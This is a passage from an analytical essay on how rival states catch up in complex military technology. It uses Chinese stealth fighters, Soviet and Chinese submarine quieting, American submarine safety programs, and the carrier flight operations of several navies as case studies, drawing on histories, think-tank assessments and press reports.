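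China saved little by copying, which is stronger evidence for their thesis. Its program took about as long as the American one, despite the stolen designs. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 percent, although the figures work out at 16 to 30 percent. Either way, the saving is modest for an aircraft they considered inferior, and wages and exchange rates could explain much of it.

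The test may also be easier than it looks. Growth rates are highest in countries that start poor, and China's aircraft industry in the 1990s was decades behind. Germany in 1906 was already an advanced industrial country, with Krupp's steelworks and a chemical industry that gave it better propellants. Its success might therefore owe more to this industrial base than to the simplicity of battleships. With two cases that differ in complexity, starting point, budget and much else, no one can separate these influences. Cost is especially hard to separate from complexity because the two tend to rise together. A follower may fail because it cannot integrate a more complex weapon or because it cannot afford enough attempts.

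Gilli and Gilli make two more comparisons that hold some of these things constant. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, yet by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in many areas of high technology and had American help, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Small production runs probably explain part of the cost, but not why the F-2 performed no better.

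The other comparison is with a state reproducing its own weapon. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft, even though it had every blueprint. Some of the $10 billion would presumably have paid for factories and tools, so the sum overstates the cost of lost know-how.

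Secrecy limits all of this evidence. Almost nobody outside the two governments has measured how visible a J-20 or an F-22 is to radar. Gilli and Gilli had little information on the J-20's radar and its ability to combine sensor data, so they inferred weakness there from problems with its flight-control software, which they considered easier to write. That is a reasonable guess, but a company can be bad at one kind of software and good at another. Some of their evidence on the engines came from anonymous sources.

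### Farley's objection

Robert Farley, who teaches military affairs at the University of Kentucky, discussed the thesis in a series of articles in 2019. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019), he wrote that if the thesis was right, the first mover's advantage in military technology might be growing. But he objected that China, although behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else.

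Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that having the second-best technology may bring little benefit. A stealth aircraft has to evade an enemy's radar, and tiny defects such as badly tightened fasteners can reveal it. Radar also keeps improving, so a design that was stealthy enough when work began may not be by the time the aircraft enters service. They added that stealth had spread slowly. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors had been publishing technical insights since the 1980s. Yet in 2019 no other country had a bomber like the American B-2, which had first flown thirty years earlier.

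The reply explains why a small shortfall can matter in combat, but not how China came to be second. Russia had designed advanced fighters for decades and had taught China to assemble one of them, so if experience were decisive, Russia should have stayed ahead. Russia has its own stealth fighter, the Su-57, but deliveries have continued only at a modest pace, according to Justin Bronk's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a late-2025 assessment for the British defense institute RUSI. Bronk also says Chinese air-defense missile systems generally have more sophisticated sensors than Russian ones because China's electronics and software industry is better funded and more capable. If that also holds for aircraft, civilian industry helps more than Gilli and Gilli allow, and a richer follower can overtake a more experienced organization.

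### China's aircraft in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, according to RUSI, the Chinese air force had about 50 J-20s, which were still technologically immature, and received about 20 more a year. By mid-2025 it had about 300 in service, and by late 2025 factories were reportedly producing around 120 a year of upgraded versions that Bronk calls technologically mature. Bronk expects about 1,000 by 2030. China has also begun small-scale production of the J-35, a lighter stealth fighter for its air force and navy. These numbers are estimates from open sources, but the increase would be large even if they were far off.

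China had therefore moved from a first J-20 to large-scale production about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. It is still unclear whether the J-20 has matched the F-22's performance, because RUSI does not compare their radar visibility or engines. Large-scale production also does not show that the aircraft are dependable, which would require figures on how many can fly on a given day and how often their engines need repair.

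Andrea Gilli told Gady in 2019 that globalization and similar trends would not deprive the American defense industry of its advantage anytime soon, though some countries might catch up with time and effort. Six years later, RUSI concluded that the West's traditional edge in air power was no longer guaranteed in the Indo-Pacific. Gilli's timing now looks too confident, but his claim that catching up takes time and effort has held up better, since China had to spend about two decades developing and testing its own aircraft despite everything it had stolen or bought. Heavy spending produced weak engines and a flawed fighter for years before output rose sixfold. Know-how that accumulated slowly and then supported rapid expansion would explain this pattern, but so might a decision to buy more aircraft once the design was good enough. The published record does not show which mattered more.

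China had to improve its pilots as well as its aircraft. Horowitz treats a military innovation as a system for using force, of which hardware is only one part. (Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to Gilli and Gilli in a 2019 *International Security* correspondence.) Before 2020, Chinese aircrews generally followed rigid plans and relied on controllers to direct them. By 2025 they routinely flew complex exercises that combined fighters, bombers, tankers, radar aircraft and ships. RUSI attributes the change partly to more realistic competitions and partly to training by experienced former Western aircrew. Hiring these aircrew seems to have transferred useful know-how, but the pilots still needed years of practice, and Western forces keep an advantage in operational experience.

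China is no longer the follower in some fields. Its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles have a considerably longer range than their American and European equivalents, according to RUSI. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots flying Chinese fighters used the export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales. Gilli and Gilli noted that China paid less attention to combat aircraft than to missiles and warships during the Cold War, so its lead in missiles could reflect longer practice. They also regarded missiles as comparatively simple. If so, China may have taken the lead in missiles first because they require less integration.

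Roggeveen (2026), in *China's Military Is Now Leading*, argues that China has changed from an imitator of Western technology into a leader in various fields, including military innovation. The main evidence is the parade of September 2025, at which China displayed new aircraft, drones and missile systems. A parade can show that a weapon exists, but not how well it works or whether a military can keep it working. The same caution applies to the two next-generation fighter designs that China test-flew in 2025. RUSI considers both almost certainly still prototypes, and expects China to have its first next-generation aircraft in service by 2030.

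## Nuclear submarines

Navies have operated nuclear submarines since 1954, and six countries have built them. That record is long enough to compare when a rival launched its first boat with when it had quiet, dependable ones. Because governments keep noise measurements secret, most public comparisons rest on congressional testimony and analysts' estimates.

### What has to fit together

A submarine's reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water under high pressure. The hot water boils a separate supply of water into steam, which drives turbines that turn the propeller and generate electricity. None of this needs air, so the boat can stay underwater for months if other machines make oxygen and remove the carbon dioxide the crew exhales. Heavy shielding protects the crew from radiation. Everything must fit inside the pressure hull, a thick steel shell that withstands the pressure of the sea.

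Changing one part of a nuclear submarine tends to cause problems in others. A submerged submarine must weigh as much as the water it displaces, so designers who add shielding have to save weight elsewhere or enlarge the hull. A larger hull meets more resistance, so the same reactor drives it more slowly. In the 1950s France tried to build a submarine reactor that ran on natural uranium, because it had no plant to enrich the fuel. Such reactors are much bulkier than those using enriched uranium, and the navy gave up when the reactor proved too large and heavy for the boat.

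American engineers faced a similar problem when they designed USS *Thresher*, launched in 1960, to be quiet. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003) describes how they mounted most of the rotating machinery on a flexible raft that kept the machinery's vibrations out of the hull. The raft required a bigger hull, so *Thresher* was a few knots slower than the previous class, which had the same reactor. The pipes that brought in seawater for cooling had to bend with the raft while holding water at great pressure. The designers of a smaller boat, *Tullibee*, replaced the noisy gears between turbine and propeller with an electric motor. But *Tullibee* had only a sixth of *Thresher*'s power and could barely reach 20 knots.

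A submarine's own noise also drowns out the sounds its crew is listening for on sonar. The crew has to run the reactor safely and notice when a worn bearing or a loose fitting makes the boat louder.

### First boats

| Country | First nuclear submarine | Launched | Entered service | Years after *Nautilus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Nautilus* | 1954 | 1954 | – |
| Soviet Union | K-3 | 1957 | 1958 | 4 |
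| Britain | *Dreadnought* | 1960 | 1963 | 9 |
| France | *Le Redoutable* | 1967 | 1971 | 17 |
| China | Type 091 | 1970 | 1974 | 20 |
| India | *Arihant* | 2009 | 2016 | 62 |
| Brazil | *Álvaro Alberto* | Not yet | Not yet | – |

The Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine, K-3, followed the first American one by only about four years. It was fast but loud, and a fire on board in 1967 killed 39 of its crew.

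The other lags are weaker evidence of difficulty, because the countries started at different times and had different amounts of help. Britain put an American reactor in its first boat. India began its program in the 1970s, rented a Soviet nuclear submarine from 1988 to 1991 and had Russian help with its reactor. Even so, Indian newspapers reported that *Arihant* spent much of 2017 out of action because someone had left a hatch open and seawater had flooded the propulsion compartment. India announced the submarine's first patrol with nuclear missiles in 2018, nine years after the boat was launched.

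Brazil's navy started its program in 1979 and could enrich uranium by the late 1980s. A French company has helped with the hull but not with the reactor. Workers cut steel for a first section of hull in 2023, and the navy does not expect to have the submarine before the 2030s. Brazil has repeatedly cut the program's budget, so the delay is weak evidence about how hard the engineering is.

### Where the noise comes from

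Water flowing over the hull makes sound at a wide range of frequencies, much like the background noise of the sea. A fast-turning propeller does the same through cavitation, in which bubbles form at the blades and collapse. Pumps, generators and gears each hum at particular frequencies, and engineers call these steady notes tonals. The propeller produces a tonal too:

blade-rate frequency = number of blades × revolutions per second

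A seven-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a 14-hertz tone, too low for most people to hear. Low-frequency sound travels very far underwater.

In the 1950s the United States began laying lines of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS. According to Cote, these could at first detect ships at roughly 100 miles. Engineers then added equipment that split the sound into narrow frequency bands and averaged each band over time. A band containing a steady hum has a higher average than it would with random noise alone, so even a faint hum eventually stands out. Under some conditions this extended the range across a whole ocean basin. Diesel submarines were loud only when they ran their engines, but the first nuclear submarines were loud all the time because their reactors' cooling pumps never stopped.

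An enemy can detect a submarine from a single tonal, a steady sound at one frequency. If a submarine has ten equally loud tonals and its builders eliminate nine, the enemy can still hear the tenth from about as far away as before. The builders therefore get most of the benefit only after they have quieted every loud source, much as in Kremer's model of production, where one bad task spoils the product.

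### How the Soviet Union became quiet

*Thresher* gave the United States a large lead in quietness. In 1965 Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress there was "no real magic" in the technology. He credited many small steps, in which engineers examined every machine, its mounting and its connections to the outside. It helped that the Navy practiced hunting its own submarines and could measure how loud they were.

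Building a quiet submarine took careful quality control as well as a good design. USS *Gurnard*, the first *Sturgeon*-class submarine built at the Mare Island shipyard, was surprisingly noisy. Investigators traced the noise to many small imperfections in equipment that suppliers had delivered and the yard had not checked carefully enough. They found no particular flaw in the design, so a rival with a full set of blueprints could have built an equally noisy boat.

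For nearly twenty years, American experts kept wrongly predicting that the Soviet Union would take the same steps. The second generation of Soviet nuclear submarines, which appeared from 1968, was still easy to find. In 1972 USS *Guardfish* followed a Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific for more than three weeks. Navy scientists confidently predicted that a quiet Soviet submarine would appear in 1976, but the one that appeared was also noisy.

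The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, finally surprised the US Navy with its quietness. American sonar could still pick up the beat of its propeller, and Cote infers from this that Soviet engineers had quieted the other machinery, probably with rafts like *Thresher*'s. They did so about 18 years after *Thresher* was launched.

A spy had probably given the Soviet Union a reason to make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American sailor, sold it naval secrets for nearly 20 years, until his arrest in 1985. According to USNI News (2014), the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded that Walker had given Moscow access to data on weapons and sensors, naval tactics and submarine training. Cote says the information showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were. They learned this at once, but took years to make the machinery quiet.

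The Soviet Union also needed the more accurate machine tools that Gilli and Gilli found it lacked. A quiet propeller's blades have a complicated curve that reduces the blade-rate tonal, and cutting that curve requires accurate tools. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* lists the Soviet purchase of four two-storey milling machines for $17.4 million in April 1981. Each machine could move along nine axes at once. Western countries had banned such sales, but the Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway passed the machines off as simpler ones.

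The Toshiba machines cannot explain why the Victor III was quiet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company supplied them in 1983 and 1984, when the Victor III had been at sea for about five years. Toshiba claimed in 1987 that the Soviets already had French equipment for making propellers, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The new propellers mattered more for the next class, the Akula, which combined them with the Victor III's quiet machinery. The first Akula entered service at the end of 1984, so its designers must have done most of their work before the machines arrived.

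Cote judges that the Akula was about as quiet as American *Sturgeon*-class boats (in service from 1967) and early *Los Angeles*-class boats (from 1976). The Soviet Union therefore took about 17 years to match the older class and about 8 to match the newer one. The latest American boats were still quieter, and most of the Soviet fleet was much louder than the Akula. But SOSUS could no longer reliably find the best Soviet submarines. One participant recalled that the entire US Navy had to deploy to find and follow a single boat.

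The sale of the milling machines is some evidence against a strong version of the integration explanation, because it let the Soviet Union overcome a serious obstacle for a trivial sum. However, a better propeller would have done little to quiet a submarine whose pumps and gears were still loud. The purchase was valuable because Soviet engineers had already spent years quieting the rest of the boat.

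### Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Soviet accident record

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from 1949 to 1982. His office, now called Naval Reactors, had authority over the reactors from design to disposal. It chose materials, supervised suppliers, wrote operating procedures and trained the operators. Rickover interviewed the officers who would run the reactors. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either the Navy or the commission to overrule him.

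The program tested as much as possible on land. In 1953, before *Nautilus* was ready, engineers in the Idaho desert built a full-size copy of its power plant inside a section of hull and ran it long enough to power an Atlantic crossing. Crews then trained on it. Such a test lets engineers find faults in the reactor before those faults can combine with others in the rest of the boat.

Rickover's standards did not cover the whole submarine. On April 10, 1963, *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. A court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and that the spray had short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Some later analysts think that an electrical fault came first, but in both accounts several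 systems failed together.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, and 14 percent fell below the standard. If the sample was representative, the boat went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

The Navy responded within months with the SUBSAFE program. It applies to every part that keeps the sea out of a submarine or helps the crew recover from flooding. The builder must have records of what each part is made of, who installed it and which tests it passed. If the records are missing, the Navy treats the part as defective until someone proves otherwise. Safety staff audit the work and do not answer to the construction program's manager.

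Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training must have contributed to this improvement along with SUBSAFE. The rules are simple enough for any navy to copy, but it is harder to keep thousands of welders, suppliers and inspectors following them for sixty years, especially when a boat is behind schedule.

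The Soviet record was much worse. In 1961 a reactor on K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. Fires sank K-8 in 1970 and *Komsomolets* in 1989. K-429 flooded and sank in 1983, and K-219 sank in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, so more of them could have accidents, but they spent less time at sea. Cote estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the roughly 65 Soviet ballistic missile submarines were in port at any given time in peacetime, while American ones spent more than half their time on patrol. Some of this difference was deliberate, because the Soviet Navy planned to send its boats out in a crisis.

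The Soviet Union also tried bolder designs. Its Alfa class, with a titanium hull and a reactor cooled by liquid metal, reached 41 knots, faster than any American submarine. In port, the Alfa needed constant steam from shore to keep the metal from solidifying, and the Soviet navy soon stopped building the class. The United States had tried a liquid-metal reactor in one submarine in the 1950s and then returned to pressurized water. With the Alfa, the Soviet Union took the lead in speed while remaining behind in dependable operation.

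### China's long climb

China approved its submarine project in 1958, and the Soviet Union refused to help. According to *People's Liberation Army Navy Nuclear Submarines* (Carlson, 2023), the designers studied textbooks, articles and an American toy model of a missile submarine. They examined several civilian ship reactors and chose the type that was easier to build. The reactor of the Soviet icebreaker *Lenin* was about 10 meters tall, too tall for the planned hull, which was 9 meters across.

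Carlson concludes that China's first nuclear submarines were functional but not effective. The first Type 091 entered service in 1974, but it had many mechanical problems and was about as loud as the first Soviet boats. Its intended torpedo took so long to develop that China's nuclear submarines carried no torpedoes until 1989, 15 years after the first one entered service.

Carlson compares each later class with the Soviet submarine that was about as noisy. The gaps follow from the years in which the Soviet classes entered service:

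| Chinese class | Year | Soviet boat of similar noise | Year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 091 | 1974 | November | 1958 | 16 |
| Type 093 | 2006 | Victor I | 1967 | 39 |
| Type 093A, early | 2015 | Victor II | 1972 | 43 |
| Type 093A, late | 2017 | Victor III | 1978 | 39 |
| Type 093B | 2022 | Sierra I | 1984 | 38 |

These are estimates, and the 2022 date is when satellite images first showed a Type 093B outside its construction hall. Even so, China's parity lag behind the Soviet Union grew from 16 years to about 40 and has stayed there. In January 2018, a Japanese destroyer and patrol aircraft tracked a Type 093A for two days until it surfaced.

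Russia began to help China in the mid-1990s, partly by selling it diesel submarines whose machinery rested on air-filled mounts, which absorb vibration better than rubber and metal ones. Carlson estimates that China had its own version of the mount by about 2004. China later copied a more advanced type, which Russia had probably sold it in 2002 or 2003. Its version was available by about 2010 and probably went into the boats of 2017.

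Fitting the mounts into a submarine was harder than copying them. The old mounts were about 3 inches tall, and the new ones were up to 8. The machinery has to line up with the propeller shaft, which runs along the center of the hull, so raising it would have meant redesigning the whole drive. According to Carlson, the designers probably made room by giving up the second layer of mounts that the early Type 093 had. A 9-meter hull also had no space for a large raft of the Western kind. The Akula's hull is 10.9 meters across at its widest and has about 47 percent more room per meter of length. China needed a wider hull to make its submarines much quieter, and that required a more powerful reactor.

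That became the Type 095. Carlson and Wang (2023), in *A Brief Technical History of PLAN Nuclear Submarines*, predicted that it would have a large raft and a pumpjet, a shrouded propeller that is usually quieter than an open one. They thought it could approach the Improved Akula I, a Soviet-designed boat of around 1990. The first Type 095 went into the water in early 2026. In September, Rahmat (2026), in *Satellite image confirms pumpjet propulsor on China's Type 095 SSN*, reported the clearest evidence yet of the pumpjet. By November, two boats were fitting out or on trials and a third was nearly ready to launch, according to a Janes analysis relayed in *大陸第三艘095型核潛艦傳將下水* (2026) on the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞. Satellite images can confirm the pumpjet but not how quiet the boat is.

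China can now build nuclear submarines faster than the United States. It launched ten from 2021 to 2025, while the United States launched seven, according to figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026). The institute still regards the submarines' noise as the main limit on how China can use them. It believes the Type 094 missile submarines stay in the South China Sea, where other forces can protect them.

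That judgment may be out of date, because it relies on a 2009 US Navy report. According to Kristensen, who publicized the report at the time, the Navy rated the Type 094 noisier than Soviet missile submarines built more than 30 years earlier. China had only two Type 094s then, and Carlson considers the fifth and sixth much quieter.

The reliability of Chinese submarines is harder to judge from outside. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) cites the Pentagon's finding that the first Type 041, a new and smaller boat, sank at its pier, possibly because of corruption in procurement. Yet on July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile into the South Pacific, apparently the first such submarine launch China has publicly acknowledged since 1982.

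### Priorities, money, secrecy and upheaval

Ira Dyer, an MIT acoustics expert quoted in The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*, had the impression that Soviet leaders did not care about noise for many years. If so, part of the Soviet lag in reaching parity was a choice. A serious effort that began around 1970, soon after Walker's first deliveries, would have taken about 8 years to produce the Victor III and 14 to produce the Akula. Those are still long times for a country that had already built dozens of nuclear submarines. Cote thought the Soviets would catch up quickly if the Americans relaxed, because the lead depended on attention to detail rather than on a breakthrough.

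A lack of money explains Brazil's delays better than the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Navy could afford a larger submarine fleet than the American one, but it had trouble getting shipyards to accept the cost of strict quality control, because the yards belonged to powerful ministries that did not answer to the navy. The problem was partly money, but the Soviet Navy also often lacked the authority that Rickover's office had to reject a supplier's work.

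Secrecy mattered most in hiding how well the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. Until John Walker passed them American secrets, Soviet commanders apparently did not know how easily American submarines could follow theirs, so they had less reason to spend money on making them quieter. Secrecy about quieting methods seems to have mattered less. The basic idea of putting machinery on soft mounts was no secret, and China needed years to make use of mounts that it had bought and could take apart.

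Political upheaval slowed China's program. China suspended the project from 1963 to 1965 to concentrate on nuclear weapons, and its submarine yard had no nuclear boats under construction from 1988 to 1998. Subtracting about 13 years for these interruptions would cut the Type 093's gap from 39 years to 26, and the Cultural Revolution caused further delay. Erickson (2026), in *China's Nuclear Submarine Development Quest*, credits Admiral Liu Huaqing, whom he calls China's closest equivalent to Rickover, with keeping the program going through several changes of leadership. Erickson considers the early boats less valuable than what the organization learned by building them.

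After 1999 China had steady political support, growing budgets, Russian technology and the knowledge that the problem could be solved. China still needed 11 years to reduce its submarines' noise from the level of the Victor I to that of the Victor III, exactly as long as the Soviet Union had taken. Shipyard capacity accounts for some of this, since missile submarines occupied the building hall for much of the period. But if missing information had been the main obstacle, China should have been much faster than the Soviet Union.

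## Aircraft carriers

Britain, the United States and Japan developed aircraft carriers at nearly the same time. Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first ship with a full-length flat flight deck, in September 1918. The United States followed with *Langley*, a converted coal ship, in March 1922, and Japan with *Hōshō* that December. A British pilot made the first landing on *Hōshō*. At the end of 1941, Japan sent six large carriers across the Pacific to attack Pearl Harbor.

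Later entrants took much longer. The Soviet Union had no carrier that could operate conventional fighters, rather than just vertical-takeoff ones, until around the end of 1990, and China had none until 2012. Counting from *Argus*, these first-example lags are 72 and 94 years, but they mostly reflect when the two governments decided to try.

Early carriers were also easier to fly from. When Edwin Dunning first landed a fighter on a moving British warship in 1917, the ship was steaming so fast into the wind that the aircraft barely moved relative to the deck, and men caught it by hand. (Dunning died in another attempt five days later.) A modern carrier jet weighs about 20 tons and comes in at around 150 miles per hour. The first three navies started with slow, light aircraft and improved their skills as the aircraft got faster, whereas a navy that starts now has to begin with jets.

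### Hull, equipment, aircraft and practice

The hull is the easiest part of an aircraft carrier to acquire. In 1998 a Chinese buyer paid Ukraine about $20 million for an unfinished Soviet ship, which became China's first carrier, the *Liaoning*.

The launch and recovery equipment is harder to build. A catapult launches a heavily loaded aircraft off a short deck. The cheaper alternative is a ski-jump, an upward-curving ramp from which aircraft take off on their own engines, but it limits the fuel and weapons they can carry and rules out the heavier propeller-driven radar planes. To land, a pilot lowers a hook that catches one of several wires across the deck, and machinery below lets out the wire and absorbs the aircraft's energy.

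Navies that already had carrier crews could copy new equipment quickly. In the early 1950s Britain developed the steam catapult, the mirror landing sight and the angled deck, which lets a pilot who misses the arresting wires take off again without hitting parked aircraft. The US Navy adopted all three within a few years. France's present carrier uses American catapults.

Carrier aircraft need strong landing gear, a tailhook and protection from salt water. China based its first carrier fighter, the J-15, on a Soviet prototype it bought from Ukraine.

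Practice is the hardest part of carrier capability to acquire. In June 1944 Japan fought the Battle of the Philippine Sea with nine carriers and about 450 carrier aircraft. Many of its experienced pilots had died by then, and their replacements had little training. Six of the carriers survived, but Japan lost most of the aircraft in two days. The battle does not isolate the effect of training, because the Americans also had better fighters and more ships. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, earlier histories of the American carrier force emphasized shipbuilding and technology, while later ones paid more attention to how hard-fought its success was.

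### Launching and landing

American carriers usually work in cycles. A group of aircraft takes off, flies for an hour or two and lands just after the next group has left.

1. The day before, officers from the squadrons, maintenance, weapons and deck crews negotiate a plan for which aircraft will fly and what they will carry.
2. The aircraft handling officer uses a scale model of the deck to park the aircraft so that each can reach a catapult. Crews fuel and arm them while others move around them.
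3. The bridge turns the ship into the wind, which reduces the speed that the catapult has to supply.
4. Deck crew attach the aircraft's nose gear to the catapult, and a panel rises behind it to deflect the exhaust. The pilot and the catapult crew confirm the aircraft's weight, because too weak a launch would drop it into the sea. The catapult then accelerates it to flying speed in two or three seconds.
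5. The previous group is now waiting to land and burning fuel. The deck crew clear the landing area.
6. Operators set the arresting gear for the next aircraft's weight and speed. Landing signal officers, who are experienced pilots standing beside the deck, watch the approach and can order the pilot to go around. The pilot goes to full power on touching the deck in case the hook has missed.
7. The deck crew free the hook, move the aircraft away and reset the wire, all in about a minute.

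Delays spread quickly. If one jet blocks the arresting wires for five minutes, every aircraft waiting to land behind it needs five more minutes of fuel. The air traffic controllers may then ask for a tanker, and launching it requires a free catapult and a clear path to that catapult across the same crowded deck.

### How a crew of newcomers stays safe

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, tried to explain how American carriers run flight operations safely with young crews who keep leaving. They followed USS *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise* through training and across the Pacific. Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and nearly the whole crew turned over about every 40 months.

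The ships stayed safe partly because many people checked the same thing. For each landing, four teams in separate compartments set four arresting engines for the aircraft's weight. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft could pull the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft could let it roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened as operators called out the settings. Experienced listeners paid little attention to routine talk but reacted at once to anything unexpected.

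By April 1987 *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million engine settings, without a reported setting error that cost an aircraft. Veterans thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers put the rate at about one in a million settings. Ordinary people could achieve this rate if operators got one setting in a thousand wrong and the listeners caught 999 of every thousand errors. Nobody knows the real proportions, because crews did not record the errors they corrected.

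Authority also shifted with the situation. The ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Superiors did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. Officers settled the daily plan mostly by arguing with one another, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree.

Training never stopped, and almost everyone was both a student and a teacher. Schools on shore taught only the basics. Manuals covered individual tasks and past mistakes, but not how to make the whole ship work smoothly. Long-serving chief petty officers, who moved between similar ships, carried much of this knowledge. *Carl Vinson* once tried to install a computer system that would have needed almost complete information about how the ship worked. Rochlin and colleagues considered that nearly impossible, since probably no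 one in the Navy knew all the tasks and how they fitted together.

A rival that hired a few officers would therefore gain only part of the ship's capability. The high turnover also shows that this capability did not depend on particular people, as long as enough experienced crew members remained to teach the rest.

Interruptions had visible effects. The first crew of a new carrier could not park aircraft efficiently, partly because the builders had installed the deck model at right angles to the actual deck. Another carrier lost two weeks of training to cost cutting and had to finish preparing during a demanding exercise, which put its crew and equipment at greater risk.

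The study covered only successful crews in one navy, so it cannot show which practices were essential. For example, the researchers credited crew turnover with keeping people alert, but turnover also slowed learning, and crews often lost improvements before they could spread. Without a comparison with more stable crews, the claimed benefit is only a plausible interpretation.

### Forty years of learning to fly jets

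The safe operations of 1987 came only after decades of heavy losses. In *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, Robert Rubel (2010), a former naval aviator, counted almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew that the Navy and Marine Corps lost from 1949 to 1988, an average of about 300 aircraft and more than 200 people a year. The totals cover helicopters, trainers and patrol planes as well as jets. They include some combat losses, but accidents caused the great majority.

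The United States ended the Second World War with the best carrier aircraft in the world and extensive experience flying them. Some of that experience became a handicap when jets arrived. Pilots used to slower aircraft had trouble adjusting, and early jets burned fuel so fast that they could not wait long to land. In 1950, off Korea, a staff tried to transfer 64 jets from one carrier to another in bad weather. The jets had no airfield on shore to divert to, the decks were pitching, and the planners had not allowed enough for the jets' short endurance. Many of the aircraft broke up on landing.

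Engineers had to learn by trial and error that fast jets needed features such as powered controls with backup hydraulics, automatic stabilization and ejection seats. The Navy feared Soviet jet bombers, so it ordered some aircraft into production before it finished testing them. Twenty-two naval fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the next 46 years.

The worst year was 1954, when naval aviation lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew and had more than 50 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Captain James Flatley had written a critical report on safety the year before, and the Navy gradually made changes. It created squadrons to train new pilots on the aircraft they would fly in the fleet, standardized procedures, trained safety officers and improved accident investigations. It also published a magazine about accidents and near misses. Many pilots resisted because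 they saw improvisation as part of being a good aviator. The Navy was also reluctant to copy the Air Force, which had imposed discipline earlier.

By Rubel's measure, the transition ended only in the late 1980s, when the Navy's accident rate fell to the Air Force's level. New procedures were part of the reason, but the F/A-18 Hornet, which arrived in 1983, was also much easier to fly and maintain than its predecessors. The accident rate is now usually one per 100,000 flight hours or lower. The number of naval aircraft destroyed fell even further, to seven in 2015 according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, partly because the Navy now flies less.

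The F-8 Crusader had a particularly bad safety record. Of the 1,261 built, 1,106 had mishaps. Rubel counts all of these as losses, although a damaged aircraft can sometimes return to service.

A latecomer does not have to repeat all of this. It can buy or design jets with ejection seats and computerized controls, and it knows from the start that it needs standard procedures. The work therefore took forty years partly because the task was difficult and partly because it was being done for the first time.

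### From the *Kuznetsov* to the *Fujian*

The Soviet Union moved toward large carriers in steps. It built helicopter carriers in the 1960s, ships for vertical-takeoff jets in the 1970s, and then the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, which had a ski-jump and arresting wires. In 1987, while workers were still fitting the ship out, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that the Soviet Navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each before it approached Western flying rates. They doubted that it would match American operations before 2000, if ever, and expected deaths along the way.

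The forecast looks right, but the Soviet Union broke up about a year after the ship entered service, and Russia had little money to train its crew. During its 2016 combat deployment off Syria, *Kuznetsov* lost two fighters in three weeks, at least one of them after an arresting wire snapped. The repairs that followed were still unfinished in 2025, when the chairman of Russia's state shipbuilding company said there was no point in continuing them.

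China finished the *Kuznetsov*'s sister ship as the *Liaoning* in 2012 and built a similar carrier, the *Shandong*, which entered service in 2019. Its third carrier, the *Fujian*, has a flat deck. China skipped steam catapults and gave the ship electromagnetic ones, which use a linear motor. It launched the *Fujian* in June 2022 and commissioned it on November 5, 2025. The J-35 stealth fighter and the KJ-600 radar plane have both flown from it.

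A year later, the *Fujian* could operate but had not yet shown it could fight for long. *One year on, Fujian carrier pushes toward full combat capability* (Liang and Guo, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted the military expert Zhang Junshe, who said the ship had "basically formed combat capability." He explained that it could sail, launch and land aircraft, and conduct basic exercises with its escorts. It still had to demonstrate continuous catapult launches with a full deck, flying at night and in rough seas, and close coordination within the group. Official media had said in April that the ship would reach full combat capability in 2026.

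The *Fujian* has trained in several Chinese seas, and *PLA’s advanced carrier Fujian transits Taiwan Strait amid military drills* (Zhang, 2026) reported its passage through the strait in June. It had not yet made a long deployment to the western Pacific. The *Liaoning*, with 14 years of practice, makes such deployments regularly. It returned in June from more than 40 days of exercises in the western Pacific and the South China Sea, according to China Military's *Navy's carrier battle group back after drill* (2026), and went out again in October.

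Song Zhongping, another Chinese expert in the Global Times article, said the *Fujian* had done in one year what took other countries years. The dates support the claim of rapid progress, but China does not publish how many aircraft the *Fujian* launches in a day, how often its catapults fail or how many accidents its pilots have.

### The trouble with USS *Gerald R. Ford*

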